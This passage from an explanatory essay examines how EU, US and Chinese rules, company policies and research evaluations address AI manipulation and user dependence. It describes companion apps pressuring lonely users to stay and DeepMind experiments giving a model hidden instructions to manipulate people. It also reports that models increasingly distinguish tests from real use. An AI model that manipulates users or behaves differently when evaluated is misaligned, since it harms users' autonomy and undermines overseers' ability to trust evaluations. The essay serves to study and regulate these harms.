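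The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading, not how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money, where attention to one problem can more easily come at the expense of another. The conflict should be smaller for lost autonomy than for extinction, because the argument begins with harms that already exist. A regulator who stops a companion app from pressuring teenagers to stay does some good whether or not premise 6 is true.

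## Laws, company policies and tests against manipulation

Some regulators can already act against an app that pressures people to stay, and several AI companies have their own rules, so AI in 2026 is not entirely "unchecked". But most of these checks protect individual users from particular systems, so they mainly address the argument's early premises and hardly address the last two.

| Check | What it does | Premises |
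|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Fines companies whose AI manipulates people in seriously harmful ways | 2 |
| EU code of practice | Commits developers to assess how manipulative their advanced models are | 1 |
| California and New York companion laws | Require reminders, and help for users in crisis | 3 |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI | Forbid companies to design for dependence | 2, 3 and 4 |
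| Google DeepMind's threshold | Calls for extra precautions with very manipulative models | 1 |
| Anthropic's constitution | Guides training away from unhealthy reliance | 2 and 3 |

The EU comes closest to addressing premise 5 with its limits on governments. Its AI Act also bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. But the Act does not cover national security, and none of these rules would give a government a reason to care about people it no longer needed.

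### A lonely user and the EU ban

The AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to AI that companies sell or use in the European Union. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, starting with manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company or other organisation supplies or uses the AI system.
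2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They do so by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a lonely man tells his companion app every night that he is going to bed, and the app replies that it will be miserable without him. He often stays for another hour.

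The first condition clearly holds if the company offers the app in the EU. The second probably does too, because the app plays on his loneliness. Even if he notices this, the Commission counts it as manipulation if he still finds it hard to resist. The company need not have planned it, since the ban also covers systems that learn during training to manipulate people. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

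The third condition is harder to prove. An authority would have to show that the replies substantially reduced the man's ability to make an informed decision, and someone who stays for a minute out of politeness has hardly lost that ability. Staying for an hour every night is better evidence, especially if the company's records show that users who receive a plain goodbye leave at once.

Many cases would probably fail the fourth condition. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half. According to the Commission, the ban could cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially suicidal, but not one that is merely humanlike and engaging. The man's case falls between these examples. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, so months of lost sleep and neglected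 friends might be enough. But the authority would have to link them to the app, and trials of companions have mostly found small average effects.

A separate clause bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely. If the user were a 15-year-old girl, this clause could apply, and the authority would have to show significant harm but not that the app had impaired an informed decision.

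*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency, even when there is no physical harm. The Commission already recognises such damage in its guidelines, but it acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that these are not binding. Ordinary consumer law may help the man more, because the EU's rules against misleading and aggressive business practices do not require significant harm.

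The harm condition also permits some manipulation that benefits people. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking. The chatbot improves their health, but they may have less control over how they decide. The ban would be even less likely to cover Krook's benevolent AI.

### Who enforces the EU's rules

The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities handle most of the rest, which would include many small companion apps that run on another company's model. As of March 2026, the Commission's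 public list had a national contact point for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Less prepared regulators may therefore be responsible for the apps that get the least public scrutiny.

Chatbots must now also tell users that they are AI. This protects people from AI that poses as a human, but it does little for users of companion apps, who already know they are talking to an AI.

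The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to extend the list of banned practices. It concluded that the ban already covers the most harmful forms of addictive design, and that the Commission should closely monitor AI companions. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need for change, largely because nobody yet had experience of enforcing the ban. An amendment in July 2026 added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to the clauses on manipulation.

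### The code for advanced models

The Act also requires companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They can comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies develop scenarios of how each harm could happen. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce it and assess the model again.

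The legal duties apply even to companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The code can address a danger to millions of people before any one of them has suffered significant harm, so it fits the argument about catastrophe better than Article 5 does. Slow dependence is not among the four risks it names. Companies must also look for other risks to public health and fundamental rights, but they have more discretion to decide that dependence is not one of them.

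### Companion laws in the United States and China

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. They also need a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm.

California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators dropped an earlier clause against using unpredictable rewards to keep users engaged. That clause would have dealt more directly with the operator's motive.

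Both laws may help in a crisis, but their three-hour reminders would not appear in most cases of ordinary dependence. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged nearly 28 minutes a day.

China's internet regulator proposed much more in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. Under the draft, companies could not design a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. The last rule would cover the lonely man's case without requiring proof that he had suffered significant harm.

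### What companies promise

Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most such measures are voluntary, and companies disagree about whether the plans should cover manipulation.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which has since been surpassed by newer models, had not reached the threshold. The threshold is meant for something like a propaganda campaign, so a model could fall well short of it and still leave many users somewhat lonelier or less capable.

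OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The first version, in 2023, had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI said it would instead deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The weak effects of hidden persuasion in everyday use offer some support for this decision, but the later experiments in which models out-argued champion debaters count against it. OpenAI has still agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, because it signed the EU code.

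In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. It estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It covers the everyday dependence that the other two policies mostly leave out. Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them, judged by whether they would endorse their reliance if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their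 having other sources of help. The constitution also warns against influencing people in ways Claude would not be comfortable disclosing.

This is a sensible standard, but someone whose wishes have adapted to the assistant may sincerely endorse their reliance on the assistant. The constitution also describes Anthropic's aims, and only tests can show how closely its models follow them.

### How researchers measure manipulation

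*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often those people change their beliefs or behaviour. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people and used Gemini 3 Pro.

In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. A third of them then read cards that favoured one fund. The rest discussed the choice with the model, which had a hidden instruction to promote one fund. For half of these, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, everyone divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. Similar experiments on public policy and health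 ended with a chance to donate to a campaign group or pay for a trial of a food supplement. (The funds, campaign groups and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

The model generally changed minds more than the cards did in finance and, to a lesser extent, public policy. It did worst in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems safe in one country may not be safe in another.

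In the public policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Yet people in the two groups often changed their minds at similar rates. Appealing to fear and guilt was associated with less change, while attacking outsiders and trying to make people distrust their surroundings was associated with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate a model's influence.

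The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the model's success came from manipulation. A conversation differs from a set of cards in many ways, and no group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly. Better explanations may account for most of the model's success, as in the earlier persuasion experiments. The researchers could not ethically cause anyone serious harm, so this kind of study cannot directly test the fourth condition of the EU ban.

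*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, comes closer to testing autonomy by checking whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating people's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps suitable social boundaries. Language models wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another model scored the answers. The 20 models tested, all since surpassed, gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently better, so developers cannot assume the problem will disappear as AI improves.

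Such a benchmark is easy to run on every new model. But it measures what a model writes to an imaginary user, and someone has to decide which answers support agency. A model that encourages learning would score well even if a real user in a hurry reasonably wanted only the answer.

### What short tests miss

Suppose an AI assistant weakens one of its users' skills by 1 per cent a month. A one-month trial would probably miss the change, but if the loss continued at that rate, it would reach about 45 per cent after five years. Companies replace their models within months, so by the end of a five-year trial, nobody would still be using the model it tested.

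Rare harms are hard to detect too. If 0.15 per cent of people are heavily attached to a chatbot, a study as large as Google DeepMind's would include about 15 of them, or five in each group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

Even a perfect test of one user and one chatbot would miss wider effects, such as a sister losing contact with the user or a government no longer needing its citizens. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviews 86 papers on large-scale harms from AI and finds that these harms tend to accumulate and rarely have a single source. One of its 13 categories is irreversible change to social structures, culture and relationships, which is close to premise 6. The paper calls for rigorous ways to assess effects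 on whole societies, and for AI providers to be responsible for the harm to society.

Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures of human influence. Statisticians could track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and estimate how many major company decisions AI makes. They could also track how much AI contributes to writing and applying laws, and whether legislation is becoming too complicated for people to follow. Citizens might then see from these figures that they were losing influence while they still had enough to bargain with.

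Dependence on AI needs to be measured differently. Yearly surveys of people's friendships and club memberships would help, but they should also test what people can do without AI, because people may not notice that they have lost a skill.

The most detailed evidence is in companies' records of conversations. Independent researchers could learn a lot from these records, but a government could use them to identify citizens who are lonely, dependent or easily persuaded, and control them more easily. Publishing totals while keeping the underlying records from the state would be safer.

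### Could these rules restrict useful speech?

A broad ban on influencing people with AI would also do harm. It might stop chatbots from talking people out of conspiracy theories or urging frightened patients to see a doctor. To avoid fines, companies could stop their models from discussing politics, health or religion. People would then have fewer arguments to consider without becoming more autonomous.

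The Commission excludes lawful persuasion from Article 5 if it is accurate and open about its aims. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative merely because AI tailors it. These distinctions help with clear cases, but officials would sometimes have to decide whether a one-sided but truthful argument was manipulative. The EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers if a company presents it in a distorting way.

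The First Amendment's protection of free speech could limit such rules in the United States. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, which left the question open.

The danger is greater where the government already controls what people may read. China's draft rules would protect users from AI designed to make them dependent, but they would also require training data that reflects "core socialist values". A regulator with that power could treat criticism of the government as manipulation.

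The objection is much weaker against rules about a company's conduct. Customers learn more when a company has to disclose a hidden sales goal. A rule that companies must let people leave when they say goodbye doesn't restrict anyone's opinions, and an inspector could check compliance without judging whether an argument was fair.
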